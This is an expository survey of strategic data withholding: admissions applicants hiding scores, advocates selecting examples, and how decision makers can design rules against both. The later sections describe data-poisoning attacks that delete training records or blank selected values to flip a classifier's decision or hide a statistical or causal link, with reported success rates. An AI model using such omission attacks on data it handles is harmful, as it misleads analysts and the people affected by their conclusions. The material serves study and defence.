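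The assumption about indifferent applicants is the weak point. Under a truthful classifier, sending everything is optimal for an applicant, but withholding something is often just as good. A low scorer whom the college will reject either way has no reason to send the score, and even a small fee would be a reason to withhold it. If all low scorers in population B still withhold their scores after the first retraining, the college keeps receiving the same records. It never learns that most low scorers deserve a place, and its error stays at 0.30, twice what it could be.

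Successful applicants can also leave gaps in the records. In the SAT and ACT example, the best rule accepts everyone with a high SAT score, whatever their ACT score. These applicants need not send their ACT scores, so after a few years the college would have little evidence of whether ACT scores predict anything. A small reward for each score sent, such as a reduced application fee, would give applicants a reason to send both without changing who gets in.

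### Collecting honest records

A college can also make disclosure compulsory temporarily. This works if it can check who has taken the test and if the applicants in that period resemble later ones. Later applicants may differ, as at Dartmouth, where the applicant pool changed after the test became optional.

Audits avoid this problem because the college can check current applicants. In population A, under the rule that accepts "high" and "none", 46% of the files without a score belong to low scorers who withheld their scores. If the testing company checked a random 400 of the files without a score, the college could estimate this share to within about five percentage points. It would also learn how many low scorers and how many untested applicants deserve a place, so it could tell population A from population B.

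Another approach is to remove applicants' reason to withhold data. Cohen and colleagues observe that a decision maker who accepts everyone, or rejects everyone, gets the same information as one who sees the original files. This again assumes that applicants report in full when they have nothing to gain by withholding. Accepting everyone also produces a high error, 0.45 in the one-test example, and rejecting everyone leaves most colleges with no outcomes to learn from. Ahmadi and colleagues add that if applicants arrive in an arbitrary order, those in the trial period may not represent the rest.

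### Learning from files that nobody has trimmed

A college without a separate honest sample can look for individual files that it can infer are complete. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) ranks learning problems by how much the decision maker sees. The decision maker sees each original file before choosing a rule in the easiest problem, and sees neither the original nor the altered file in the hardest. A college that retrains on applications faces the second-hardest problem, since it sees only what applicants send after it has announced the rule.

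Retraining on these records can lead to many more mistakes than training on the originals. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for methods that don't use randomness, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to k, the largest number of other files that one applicant can report. If the college saw the originals first, the number would grow only with log k. With ten features, an applicant with a complete file can withhold data in 1,023 ways, so k is 1,023 and its base-2 logarithm is about 10.

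*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives two conditions under which a decision maker can be sure that a file is unaltered. Applied to withholding, the first condition means that a file is complete if the college rejected it, since applicants withhold only to gain acceptance. By the second, a file is also complete if the college accepted it and would have accepted every fuller file that an applicant could have reduced to it by withholding data.

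Under the rule that accepts "high" and "none", files with a high score meet the second condition, and files without a score meet neither. A college that learned only from complete files would ignore everyone without a score, including people who never took the test. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar selection bias, because its method discarded data from people who behaved irrationally, and irrational behaviour was related to people's sensitivity to costs.

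Hutton and colleagues avoid relying on such files alone by occasionally telling an applicant, before she reports, that she will be accepted whatever she sends. To choose among n rules over T applicants, they do this with probability √(log n / T). With eight rules and 10,000 applicants, that means accepting about 144 people. The method's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most the order of √(T log n), as in ordinary online learning. The college must know which files can be sent in place of which others, and must learn the right decision even for people it rejects.

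If applicants can only withhold features, the college can do without these free acceptances by using truthful classifiers, because every file it receives then meets one of the two conditions. The Halving algorithm, for example, follows the majority vote of all candidate rules that haven't yet made a mistake. Podimata notes that it can make infinitely many mistakes when applicants are strategic. But if all n rules are truthful, withholding features can't win the vote of any rule that would have rejected the full file, so the majority vote is truthful too. Applicants then send complete files, and each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules. If one rule is perfect, the college makes at most log₂ n mistakes. This argument, too, fails if indifferent applicants withhold features.

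### When the college sees outcomes only for those it accepts

Colleges and banks rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done. In the one-test example, this stops the cycle, because once the college accepts only high scorers, it gets no new evidence about anyone else and has no reason to change the rule. That rule happens to be the best truthful classifier in population A, but in population B its error remains at 0.30.

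*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) combines this kind of feedback with strategic applicants. The name comes from a learner who can judge an apple only by tasting it. Applicants can change their features by up to a distance δ, so the decision maker raises its cutoff to offset this. An applicant who alters her file changes it only enough to reach the cutoff, so any file strictly above the cutoff is unaltered. After accepting the first few applicants unconditionally, the algorithm learns only from unaltered files. If it used all accepted files and a constant fraction of applicants had altered theirs, its estimates would remain wrong however much data it collected.

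If the population is varied enough, the algorithm's total loss compared with the best rule for honest applicants grows roughly as √T. However, *Strategic Apple Tasting* shows that clean files can become exponentially rarer as the number of features d grows, which makes the loss much larger. Accepting everyone for a longer initial period avoids this, but the loss then grows as d·T^(2/3). The test for clean files doesn't work when applicants can withhold data, because an applicant who hides a bad score may be far above the cutoff. The closest equivalent would be a truthful classifier combined with an initial period of accepting everyone.

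Missing outcomes can bias retraining even when nobody is strategic. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe two groups of borrowers, one with 90% of the population and the other with 10%, in which everyone would repay. The bank uses a simple model that can favour one group only by marking down the other. If the model starts out slightly in favour of the small group, the bank lends only to that group, so it never learns that the other 90% would repay too. It sees every loan repaid and retrains until the model favours the small group as strongly as possible.

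Their remedy assigns each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and trains against the worst case. The ranges narrow as the bank accepts similar people, provided that the probability changes only gradually between similar files. In a lending simulation with 400 retrainings, the average width of the ranges fell to 0.08, and the method came closer than any other tested to the rule that full information would have produced. But the bank can't learn how gradually the probability changes by looking only at accepted applicants, so the researchers also tested an estimate based on a small number of randomly accepted people. The main experiments also assume that a given file always implies the same chance of repayment. Withholding violates this assumption, since an applicant whose file has no score has a 57% chance of deserving a place under one rule and a 38% chance under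 another.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between decision makers instead. Suppose a college assigns files to two admissions officers at random. Among applicants whose files look alike, the lenient officer accepts 60% and the strict one 40%. The lenient officer's acceptances include 30% of all these applicants who turn out to deserve a place, and the strict officer's include 22%. The extra 20% whom the lenient officer accepts therefore include 8% who deserve a place, a rate of 40%. Chen and colleagues can extend this rate to the whole group if the unrecorded factors that make the officers disagree are unrelated to whether an applicant deserves a place. Otherwise, they can only calculate a range. A hidden test score can be one of the unrecorded factors, but when applicants decide what to send, they must not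 know which officer will read their file. The estimate also describes only applicants responding to the current rule, and a new rule may change who sends a file without a score.

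## An advocate who chooses which examples to show

The applicants described so far withheld features of a single file, but an advocate can withhold whole examples. Suppose a faculty member wants the head of department to interview a job candidate. The head only has time to read three of the candidate's papers, so she asks the faculty member, who knows them all, which three to read. She knows he will pick the best ones.

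Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, model this story. A source has n examples, drawn independently from one distribution if the candidate is good and from another if the candidate is bad, and shows m of them to the decision maker. The decision maker knows both distributions and announces in advance which selections she will accept. The source wants acceptance whether the candidate is good or bad. It withholds examples only at the time of the decision, and it cannot alter or invent them.

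### One paper out of fifty

Suppose the head reads one paper out of fifty and interviews the candidate if that paper is strong. Good candidates write a strong paper 5% of the time and bad candidates 0.5% of the time. If she picked the paper at random, she would learn very little, because even a good candidate's paper would usually be weak. But the advocate searches all fifty, and he finds a strong one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92 if the candidate is good and 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22 if the candidate is bad. His bias helps the head because it leads him to search through papers she has no time to read.

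Now suppose strong papers are common, making up 95% of a good candidate's work and 5% of a bad candidate's. A paper picked at random would be an excellent test of the candidate. The test fails when the advocate picks the paper, because he can find at least one strong paper for 92% of bad candidates.

The head can undo most of the damage by adding a requirement unrelated to quality, such as a condition on the paper's 42nd letter. If one paper in twenty meets it, a good candidate's paper is both strong and eligible with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and a bad candidate's with probability 0.0025. The acceptance rate becomes 1 − 0.9525⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91 for a good candidate (printed as 0.92 in the source paper) and 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.12 for a bad one.

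| Strong papers (good / bad candidates) | Accepted on a random paper | Accepted on the advocate's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 0.5% | 0.05 / 0.005 | 0.92 / 0.22 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| 95% / 5%, with the extra requirement | not needed | 0.91 / 0.12 |

The requirement works by shrinking the pool that the advocate can search, from fifty papers to two or three on average. His choice is still less informative than a random paper, with the two error rates adding up to 0.21 instead of 0.10. A requirement met by one paper in fifteen would do slightly better than one met by one in twenty, with acceptance rates of 0.96 and 0.15. A head who has the full list of papers, and who knows that strong ones are common, should therefore pick one herself.

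The device is more useful when only the source has the examples. Zhang and colleagues imagine a basketball scout who can watch one clip of a player, chosen by the player's coach. Even a mediocre player has a clip of a successful three-point shot. If the scout asks for one with a girl eating popcorn in the background, it is much harder to find unless the player makes three-point shots often. The scout should announce this detail only shortly before deciding, so that nobody can produce examples to fit it.

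Irrelevant details can also replace lotteries. Suppose each candidate has a single paper, which is strong half the time for good candidates and never for bad ones. A head who wants to accept at least three quarters of good candidates and at most half of bad ones must accept weak papers half the time. She could toss a coin, or she could accept the weak papers with some irrelevant feature that half of all papers have. The second method is easier for outsiders to check.

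### The best rule for a single example

When m = 1, the best rule depends only on the likelihood ratio g(x)/b(x) of the example x, where g and b are the probability densities of x for good and bad candidates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the head should accept examples whose ratio is above some threshold and reject the rest.

Let S be the set of examples she accepts, and let g(S) and b(S) be the chances that a single example falls in S. A source fails only if all n of its examples fall outside S, so the acceptance rates are

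p_g = 1 − (1 − g(S))ⁿ and p_b = 1 − (1 − b(S))ⁿ.

Suppose the head accepts some examples with a ratio of 2 and rejects others with a ratio of 5. She can take a small group of each, with equal total probability under g, and accept the second group instead of the first. This leaves g(S) unchanged, so good candidates do as well as before. But the second group has a lower probability under b than the first, so b(S) falls and p_b falls with it. The original rule was therefore not the best one. The proof assumes continuous distributions, so that groups of exactly equal probability exist. This is reasonable because examples vary in irrelevant details.

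The same formulas show how well the head can do when the source holds a very large number of examples. Let r be the largest likelihood ratio that any example has. She can accept only a small set S with a ratio close to r, chosen so that g(S) = c/n for some constant c. Then b(S) is about c/(rn). As n grows, the chance that a good source fails approaches e⁻ᶜ, and the chance that a bad source fails approaches e^(−c/r). Therefore

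1 − p_g = (1 − p_b)^r.

No rule can do better in the limit, because no set of examples has a ratio above r. (In some copies of the paper the exponent appears as a factor, which would make 1 − p_g larger than 1 in most cases.)

If the head chooses c so that both kinds of mistake are equally likely, each has a probability of 38% when r = 2, 16% when r = 10, 11% when r = 19 and 3% when r = 100. The two examples with fifty papers have ratios of 10 and 19. The one that looked hopeless has the ratio of 19, so it is the easier of the two once she can use irrelevant details.

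The head's accuracy would depend on how much the two distributions differ overall if the examples were honest and random, but with a strategic source and a large n, it depends only on the most telling kind of example, however rare. The source must hold enough examples for the rare kind to turn up. If good candidates write a brilliant paper once in 10,000 attempts and bad ones once in a million, r is at least 100, but only one good candidate in 200 will have such a paper among fifty papers.

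### Why asking for the best examples can fail

If the source must show everything (m = n), the head multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the examples and accepts when the product is high enough. When m is between 1 and n, it can be a mistake to ask for the m examples with the highest ratios and apply the same rule, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small example.

Each example is of type 0, 1 or 2, and the source shows two out of three.

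| Type | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

Suppose the head never wants to reject a good source. A good source might hold three 1s or three 2s, so she must accept a pair of 1s and a pair of 2s. Accepting these two pairs is enough, because a good source never holds a 0, and any three examples of types 1 and 2 include a matching pair. A bad source holds at least one of these pairs with probability 0.056.

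The head should reject the mixed pair, a 1 and a 2, even though it looks better than a pair of 1s, with ratios that multiply to 9 instead of 1. Accepting it would not help any good source, and it would raise the acceptance rate of bad sources to 0.104 by letting in those that hold one example of each type. A source that holds two 1s and a 2 must then leave out its best example, and one that holds a 1 and two 2s must leave out the 1, so sources cannot choose what to show by following a single ranking of examples.

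A head who could tolerate some wrongful rejections could use the simpler rule of accepting only pairs of 2s. She would reject 2.8% of good sources and accept 2.8% of bad ones, for the same total of 0.056, and the source would need to show only its best two examples. The counterexample rules out a general theorem, but asking for the best examples may still add little error in practice.

Combinations matter more when there are several kinds of bad source. Suppose each example is type 1 with probability 0.5 if the source is good, 0.99 if it is one kind of bad source, and 0.01 if it is another. If a source has ten examples, the head can ask for one of each type. A good source has a 0.998 probability of having both, while either kind of bad source has a probability below 0.1. If she asked for two examples of the same type, one of the bad sources would almost always succeed.

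Even without knowing the best rule, the head can make mistakes very unlikely by looking at more examples. She picks a set S of examples with a likelihood ratio close to r, sized so that a good source holds m√r of them on average and a bad source m/√r. She accepts if all m examples she sees are in S. With r = 4 and m = 10, a good source has 20 suitable examples on average and a bad source has 5, and the head asks for 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the probability of either mistake is at most

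exp(−½(1 − 1/√r)² m).

The error falls exponentially in m, as it would if the examples were drawn at random. The bound is conservative. For r = 4 and m = 10, it gives 29%, while a direct calculation for large n gives a 0.5% chance of rejecting a good source and a 3.2% chance of accepting a bad one.

### How hard the rules are to compute

For m = 1, a linear program finds a suitable rule even with many good and bad distributions, if each distribution is constant within each of a fixed number of pieces. A demand such as "accept this good type with probability at least p" looks complicated because of the power n, but it is equivalent to

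g(S) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n),

which is linear in the share of each piece that the rule accepts. To accept good candidates nine times in ten on the basis of one paper out of fifty, the rule needs to accept only 4.5% of the papers they write.

This relies on accepting part of a piece, which again means using irrelevant details. If the head must accept or reject each type of example as a whole, she faces the knapsack problem, because each type uses up some of her allowance for accepting bad candidates and adds to her acceptance rate for good ones. Deciding whether any fixed rule meets both targets is then NP-hard, even if the source has only one example and shows it.

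When m is above 1 and there are several bad distributions, the source's task can be NP-hard too. Suppose the head will accept only if the examples rule out every bad distribution, and each example rules out some of them. The source must then find m examples that together rule out all of them, which is the set cover problem. A good source may fail to find such a set even when it has one, so the rate of wrongful rejections could be higher than we would calculate by assuming best responses. For one good and one bad distribution, Zhang and colleagues left open whether an efficient method can find the best rule when m lies between 1 and n.

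### Sources that can reshape their examples

An advocate can often alter examples as well as select them. A musician who sends a recording to a band, for instance, can crop it to the best minute. In a second paper from 2019, *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer remove the cap on the number of examples and let the source turn each one into any of several permitted signals, which can include an empty signal that represents withholding.

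In the main illustration, a university wants to hire a strong applied researcher. Researchers have ideas that are theoretical, applied or both, and the university sees only where they publish them. A theory conference accepts ideas with a theoretical side, an applied conference accepts ideas with an applied side, and a general conference accepts all ideas.

| Researcher | Both | Applied only | Theoretical only | Could go to applied conference | Could go to theory conference |
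|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applied | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Strong theoretical | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weaker applied | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the strong applied researcher sends all her work to the general conference, the theorist can do the same and look identical. She can set herself apart from the theorist by sending more than 60% of her ideas to the applied conference, but the weaker applied researcher can match that. To set herself apart from the weaker researcher, she must send more than half her ideas to the theory conference. She can't do both in the same year, but she can alternate.

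The general test has the same form. For each set A of signals, it computes the share of a good source's examples that the source could turn into signals in A, minus the corresponding share for a bad source. The largest difference over all sets A is called the directed total variation distance, ε. In the table, ε is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 against the theorist and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 against the weaker applied researcher.

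If ε is zero, a bad source can copy whatever a good source sends, and no amount of data will separate them. If ε is positive, the decision maker counts the signals that fall in the best set A and accepts if their share is above the midpoint between what a good source and a bad source could achieve. Each kind of mistake has a probability of at most δ once the number of examples T reaches

T = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε².

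For a 5% error rate, the university needs 67 ideas to tell the strong applied researcher from the theorist, and 600 to tell her from the weaker applied researcher. Most researchers don't produce 600 ideas in a career. Under any policy, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

In general, even deciding whether ε is positive is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable when examples can change in only one direction, as with cropping or withholding. The revelation principle then holds, good sources do best by sending everything unaltered, and an efficient algorithm finds the best set A. One-way changes also reduce the number of examples needed when there are several bad types. In the general case, that number is multiplied by the number of bad types, because a good source may have to distinguish itself from each one separately. When changes go one way, it grows only logarithmically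 with the number of types.

Suppose a source's only strategy is to withhold examples, every source produces an example in every period, and the decision maker knows how many periods there were. Each gap is then a withheld example, and ε equals the ordinary distance between the two distributions, as if everyone were honest. This is a statistical analogue of the unravelling argument, and both fail when a source may truly have nothing to show. Say a safe factory has an accident in 3% of months, an unsafe one has an accident in 7%, and only accidents leave a record. The unsafe factory can withhold four sevenths of its records and look just like the safe one, so ε is zero. A regulator would have to ask for something that safe factories produce more often, such as passed inspections.

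All of these rules require the decision maker to know what bad sources look like. Zhang and colleagues also construct a rule for one-directional changes that needs only the good distribution and works against every bad distribution at a distance of at least ε. This rule needs many more examples: about 42,000 by their formula, with 100 types of example, the option of withholding, ε = 0.1 and a 5% error rate.

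### Selection without an announced rule

Economists have studied a similar question without assuming that the decision maker fixes a rule in advance. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether an evaluator learns more from the best of n examples or from a random one. Each example equals the candidate's true ability plus noise. The evaluator knows she is seeing the best of n, so she can subtract the average upward bias. The answer then depends on whether the remaining noise is more or less spread out than the noise in a random example.

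With normal noise, selection helps because the largest of ten draws has only about a third of the variance of a single draw. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection harms because the largest of ten has about 1.5 times the variance of a single draw. With Gumbel noise, which lies between the two, selection only shifts the noise upwards, so it makes no difference. In general, if F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, a larger pool helps when −log F is log-concave and harms when it is log-convex.

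These results agree with the formula for large n given earlier. With normal noise, the likelihood ratio in favour of the better candidate rises without limit as examples get higher, so r is infinite and a single selected example fully reveals the candidate's ability as n grows. With exponential noise of scale 1 and two ability levels that differ by Δ, the likelihood ratio never exceeds e^Δ. The limiting distribution that Di Tillio and colleagues derive gives 1 − p_g = (1 − p_b)^r with r = e^Δ, as in the other model.

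These findings apply to exams that let candidates choose questions. In the French *agrégation*, which selects teachers, a candidate draws two subjects and picks one to present. Whether this choice makes the exam more or less accurate depends on how the noise in performance is distributed, which an examiner could estimate from past results.

The source in this model must show exactly m examples. If it could show any number, unravelling would lead it to show them all. An evaluator might still prefer a cap, because examples take time to read. A biased researcher who is allowed to report only one result has a reason to run many experiments if each is cheap. With normally distributed noise, that single result can be worth more to the evaluator than a longer report on fewer experiments.

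### Letting opponents choose

The decision maker may be able to bring in a second party with the opposite interest. In many jury trials, the prosecution and the defence can each reject some potential jurors without giving a reason. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a judge who relies on the opinion of one juror out of n. Each side rejects the (n − 1)/2 jurors least favourable to it, which leaves the median juror. With normal or logistic noise, the median juror's opinion is more informative than a random juror's.

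*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to larger samples. One application is American mass litigation, where a court may try a few representative cases to help settle thousands of others. Letting each side nominate cases doesn't guarantee a representative set. In the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, the cases plaintiffs chose differed significantly from a random selection.

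The Quantile Mechanism resembles two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Suppose a court wants 3 cases out of 15. One side divides 13 of them into groups of 3, 5 and 5, leaving out 2, and the other side picks one case from each group. If the plaintiffs divide, they know the defence will pick the weakest case in each group, so they put the strongest 3 together, then the next 5, then the next 5. The defence picks the cases ranked 3rd, 8th and 13th, which are the middle cases of the top, middle and bottom thirds. The result is the same if the defence divides and the plaintiffs pick.

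Cohen, Klement and colleagues prove that no sample of the same size matches the ranking of the whole population more closely than the one the mechanism selects, by three standard measures of distance. In their simulation with 972 cases, the 12 selected cases are as representative as a random sample of about 259, measured by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and the population.

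Unlike the head of department, the court doesn't need to know the distribution of case strength. But both sides must know the ranking of all the cases and largely agree on it. If only one side knows the ranking, the court can ask that side to divide the cases into groups of equal size, and the court can then draw one case at random from each group. That side can't bias the sample's average, and if it dislikes risk, it will group similar cases together, which makes the sample more representative.

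Opposed advocates, however, often choose from separate pools of evidence. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study an audience that averages what it sees without allowing for selection. Suppose one finding in five has a value of 9 and the rest have 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience's average to be high and the other wants it to be low. If each fills half the display with favourable findings, the audience sees as many 9s as 4s and concludes that the average is 6.5.

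Cao and Sun propose giving each finding its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds the finding. If both advocates have the same number of slots, one can fill only a fifth of theirs with 9s, while the other fills four fifths with 4s. The audience sees one 9 for every four 4s, so the average is 5. The average is accurate here only because the advocates show different numbers of findings, despite having the same number of slots.

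Real audiences probably correct for selection only partly. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a sender shows part of a larger pool of evidence. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Cao and Sun interpret them as a sign that people are sceptical, but not sceptical enough.

### How much the assumptions matter

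Every rule for a single advocate depends on the examples being genuine. Zhang and colleagues suggest digital signatures to prevent forgery, but a signature can't prove that a source has shown everything.

The decision maker also has to know the two distributions. In the example with the extra requirement, the head believes that 5% of a bad candidate's papers are strong. If the true figure is 10%, she accepts 22% of bad candidates instead of 12%. She can't estimate the distributions directly from the papers that earlier advocates sent her, because the advocates chose the best ones.

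A wrong value of n does more damage. The same rule, designed for fifty papers, accepts about 39% of bad candidates who have written 200 and about the same share of good candidates who have written only ten. If she can see a full publication list, she can adjust the requirement to its length. For a candidate with 200 papers, for example, she could use a requirement that only one paper in eighty meets.

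When the decision maker doesn't know how many examples a source has, a source with plenty of data can imitate a better one. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses this for large datasets. Suppose a good drug works in 60% of patients and a poor one in 40%. A company that tests the poor drug on 900 patients has 360 successes and 540 failures. If it drops 300 failures, it can present 600 patients with a 60% success rate, just like an honest company with a good drug and a smaller trial. A regulator who allows for this will distrust the honest company too. Gao shows that such imitation benefits sources with a lot of data and bad news, and harms those with little data and good news. The imitation disappears as the regulator's uncertainty about the amount of data does. A public register of trials that recorded the number of patients would therefore remove much of the problem,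 even if it contained no results.

In Gao's model, a decision maker who can commit to a response does no better than in the best equilibrium without commitment. The head of department may not need to commit either. Suppose good and bad candidates are equally common, and advocates show a strong paper that meets the irrelevant requirement whenever they have one. She will then be shown a strong paper that fails the requirement about nine times as often for bad candidates as for good ones, so she has no reason to interview a candidate on the basis of such a paper. If good candidates were much more common than bad ones, she would be tempted to interview the candidate anyway, and advocates who expected this would ignore the requirement.

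## Attackers who remove training data

An attacker who removes training data wants the classifier to make mistakes or an analyst to draw a false conclusion, unlike the advocate who hides weak papers to help one candidate succeed. The attacker withholds data before training, and the decision maker trusts the remaining records. The attacker could be a company that supplies data to a bank, or an employee who manages the bank's database.

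Most research on data poisoning, the manipulation of training data, considers attackers who add false records or change true ones. Decision makers can defend against both by filtering out records that look abnormal, or by requiring each sensor or laboratory to attach a digital signature that nobody else can forge. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) points out that signatures still leave an attacker free to hide genuine data. The remaining values are all authentic, so a check for false data finds none.

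Systematic gaps in data are normal, so a decision maker who finds some can't conclude that anyone created them on purpose. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. For 91% of these columns, they could accurately predict which values were missing by using the other columns.

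### Removing whole examples

Suppose a bank accepts an applicant if at least three of the five past borrowers most similar to her repaid their loans. In order of similarity, the six closest borrowers repaid, repaid, defaulted, repaid, defaulted and defaulted. Three of the first five repaid, so she gets the loan. If someone deletes one of those three, the sixth borrower, who defaulted, joins the closest five, and the bank rejects the applicant. The deletion can change decisions only for applicants who had the deleted borrower among their closest five, so it barely affects the bank's overall accuracy.

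Barash, Farchi and colleagues tested whether omission also works against other classifiers in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021). In each trial they chose one test case, removed at most √n of the n training examples, retrained the classifier and checked whether it now misclassified that case. With 400 images of handwritten digits, for example, they removed 20. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

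| Data | Classifier | Attacker knows the classifier | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | Neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Synthetic points | Support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| Synthetic points | Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Synthetic points | Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
| Digits, two classes | Neural network | 100% | 45% |
| Film reviews | Neural network | 80% | – |
| Photographs, ten classes | Three neural networks | – | 14% to 25% |

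Accuracy on other cases barely changed. The rates for photographs are low, but they averaged 14.5%, compared with 8.5% for earlier poisoning attacks on two of the same networks.

These attackers could see the whole training set, knew which case they wanted to change and could delete any record. In the stronger version, they also knew the classifier's exact type and settings, so they could test deletions on a copy. Most of the training sets were also small. Twenty images out of 400 is 5%, but the same √n limit would allow an attacker to remove only 0.1% of a million records. The film reviews come closest to that scale, with at most 223 removed from 50,000.

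A better learning method doesn't solve the problem, because it will also fit whatever data an attacker leaves. Barash and colleagues prove that if enough of the cases in a region around the chosen case belong to the wrong category, removing the others makes any sufficiently accurate learner assign the wrong category to part of that region. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen case lies in that part, and it doesn't cover a case with no examples of the wrong category nearby.

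Barash and colleagues acknowledge that a decision maker who knows how many records there should be may notice that some are missing. But counting the records doesn't help if the attacker collected the data and chose what to pass on, because nobody else knows the original number.

### Blanking selected values

An attacker can also keep every record and blank only certain values. Suppose a bank has 100 past borrowers with high incomes, of whom 80 repaid, and 100 with low incomes, of whom 60 repaid. An attacker blanks the incomes of 25 low-income borrowers who defaulted, and the bank's analyst drops all incomplete rows. Of the 75 low-income borrowers left, 60 repaid. The repayment rate is now 80% in both groups, so income appears unrelated to repayment, although only one income in eight is missing. Blanking 25 incomes at random would have left a gap of about 20 percentage points between the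 groups.

In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu and colleagues tried this on four real data sets. In each, they targeted one predictor whose p-value was below 0.001 in the complete data. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least as strong if there were none. The predictors were income for Californian house prices, alcohol for wine quality, instalment rate for German credit risk, and sex for the progression of diabetes. The attack succeeded if it raised the average p-value above 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance.

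| Analyst's repair | Housing | Wine | Credit | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete rows | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fill gaps with the average | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| Fill gaps by regression | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.81 | – |
| MICE | < 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the first three rows, the researchers designed each attack for the repair that the analyst used, and every attack succeeded. Removing the same number of values at random never succeeded. The attacks removed between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target predictor's values, except for two attacks on the housing data, which needed about 40%.

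MICE is a popular program that fills gaps by repeatedly predicting each incomplete column from the others. The researchers had no attack designed for MICE, so the last row of the table uses the attack designed for dropped rows. With MICE, the results stayed significant in the housing and wine data, where the original evidence was overwhelming, but not in the two smaller data sets, where the evidence was weaker. The researchers used a single set of filled-in values from MICE and note that pooling several sets might make the attacks less effective.

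An attacker can succeed without knowing exactly how the analyst handles missing data. The attack designed for analysts who drop incomplete rows also succeeded in five of six tests against analysts who filled gaps with averages or by regression. The attack designed for averages succeeded in only two of six tests against analysts who dropped rows or used regression.

Checking predictions on complete records would expose some of these attacks. Hiding the role of income raised the error on California house prices by about 40%. But in the wine data, accuracy stayed at about 72%, because the other features could largely replace alcohol. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to doubt the conclusion that alcohol doesn't matter.

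### Hiding a cause from maximum likelihood

Some analysts leave gaps unfilled and use maximum likelihood, which looks for the model that makes the recorded values most probable. This works well when data are missing at random, but Koyuncu and colleagues used that assumption to hide a causal link. Their attacker blanks values so that the remaining ones look as if the link didn't exist. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions and with unlimited data, the false model then fits at least as well as any other, so collecting more data through the same attacker doesn't help.

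One experiment tested a practical version of the attack on 853 samples with measurements of 11 molecules in cells. The attacker removed about half the values for three molecules, or 13.9% of all values. When the analyst used a maximum-likelihood method, the attack hid the chosen link in 70% to 95% of trials, depending on the method's starting point. Removing the same number of values at random hid it in 15% to 50%. When the analyst filled the gaps with averages, the attack hid the link in every trial.

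The experiment has limits. The researchers treated the causal graph that one algorithm found in the complete data as the truth, although it differed from the accepted graph in 12 places. Another algorithm, based on tests of independence, missed the link even when the gaps were random, so the attack's 100% success against it is weak evidence that the attack works. In a separate simulation, a simpler attack removed 70% of the values in two columns, and the independence-based algorithm still found the link in 95% of trials.

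To blank values effectively, an attacker needs to see complete records, usually including the outcomes, and to control what the analyst receives. A data supplier might be able to do this, but an ordinary loan applicant, who controls only one file, could not.

### Defences that don't rely on spotting false data

One defence is data valuation, which scores each training record by how much it helps on a clean validation set and discards the records with the lowest scores. Koyuncu and colleagues tested two such methods after an analyst had filled the gaps with averages. On the housing data, income became significant again once the analyst discarded 30% of the records, but on the wine data, alcohol remained insignificant even after the analyst discarded half. They also report that, despite the defence, the estimated coefficients stayed six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to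 the true values.

Data valuation was designed to find harmful records that have been added to a dataset, and discarding more records can't recover a value that the attacker has hidden. It also needs clean data, and an analyst with enough clean data could estimate the disputed relationship from that data alone.

Scoring records one at a time can also underestimate what an attacker could do by removing several together. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin to 50 records with x = 1 and y = 0, and two with x = 10 and y = 10. The slope is

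Σxy / Σx² = 200 / 250 = 0.8.

Removing one of the two distant records lowers the slope by only 0.13, to 0.67, because the other record still keeps it high. Removing both lowers it to 0.

Searching every combination quickly becomes impossible. With 100 records, checking every set of ten would take about 200 days at a million sets per second. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a fast method that finds the most influential set exactly for a single coefficient in a linear model. It uses the fact that removing a set S lowers the slope by

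Σ x·r over S / Σ x² over the remaining records,

where r is the gap between a record's y and the original line. In the example, r is 2 for each distant record, so removing both gives 40/50 = 0.8.

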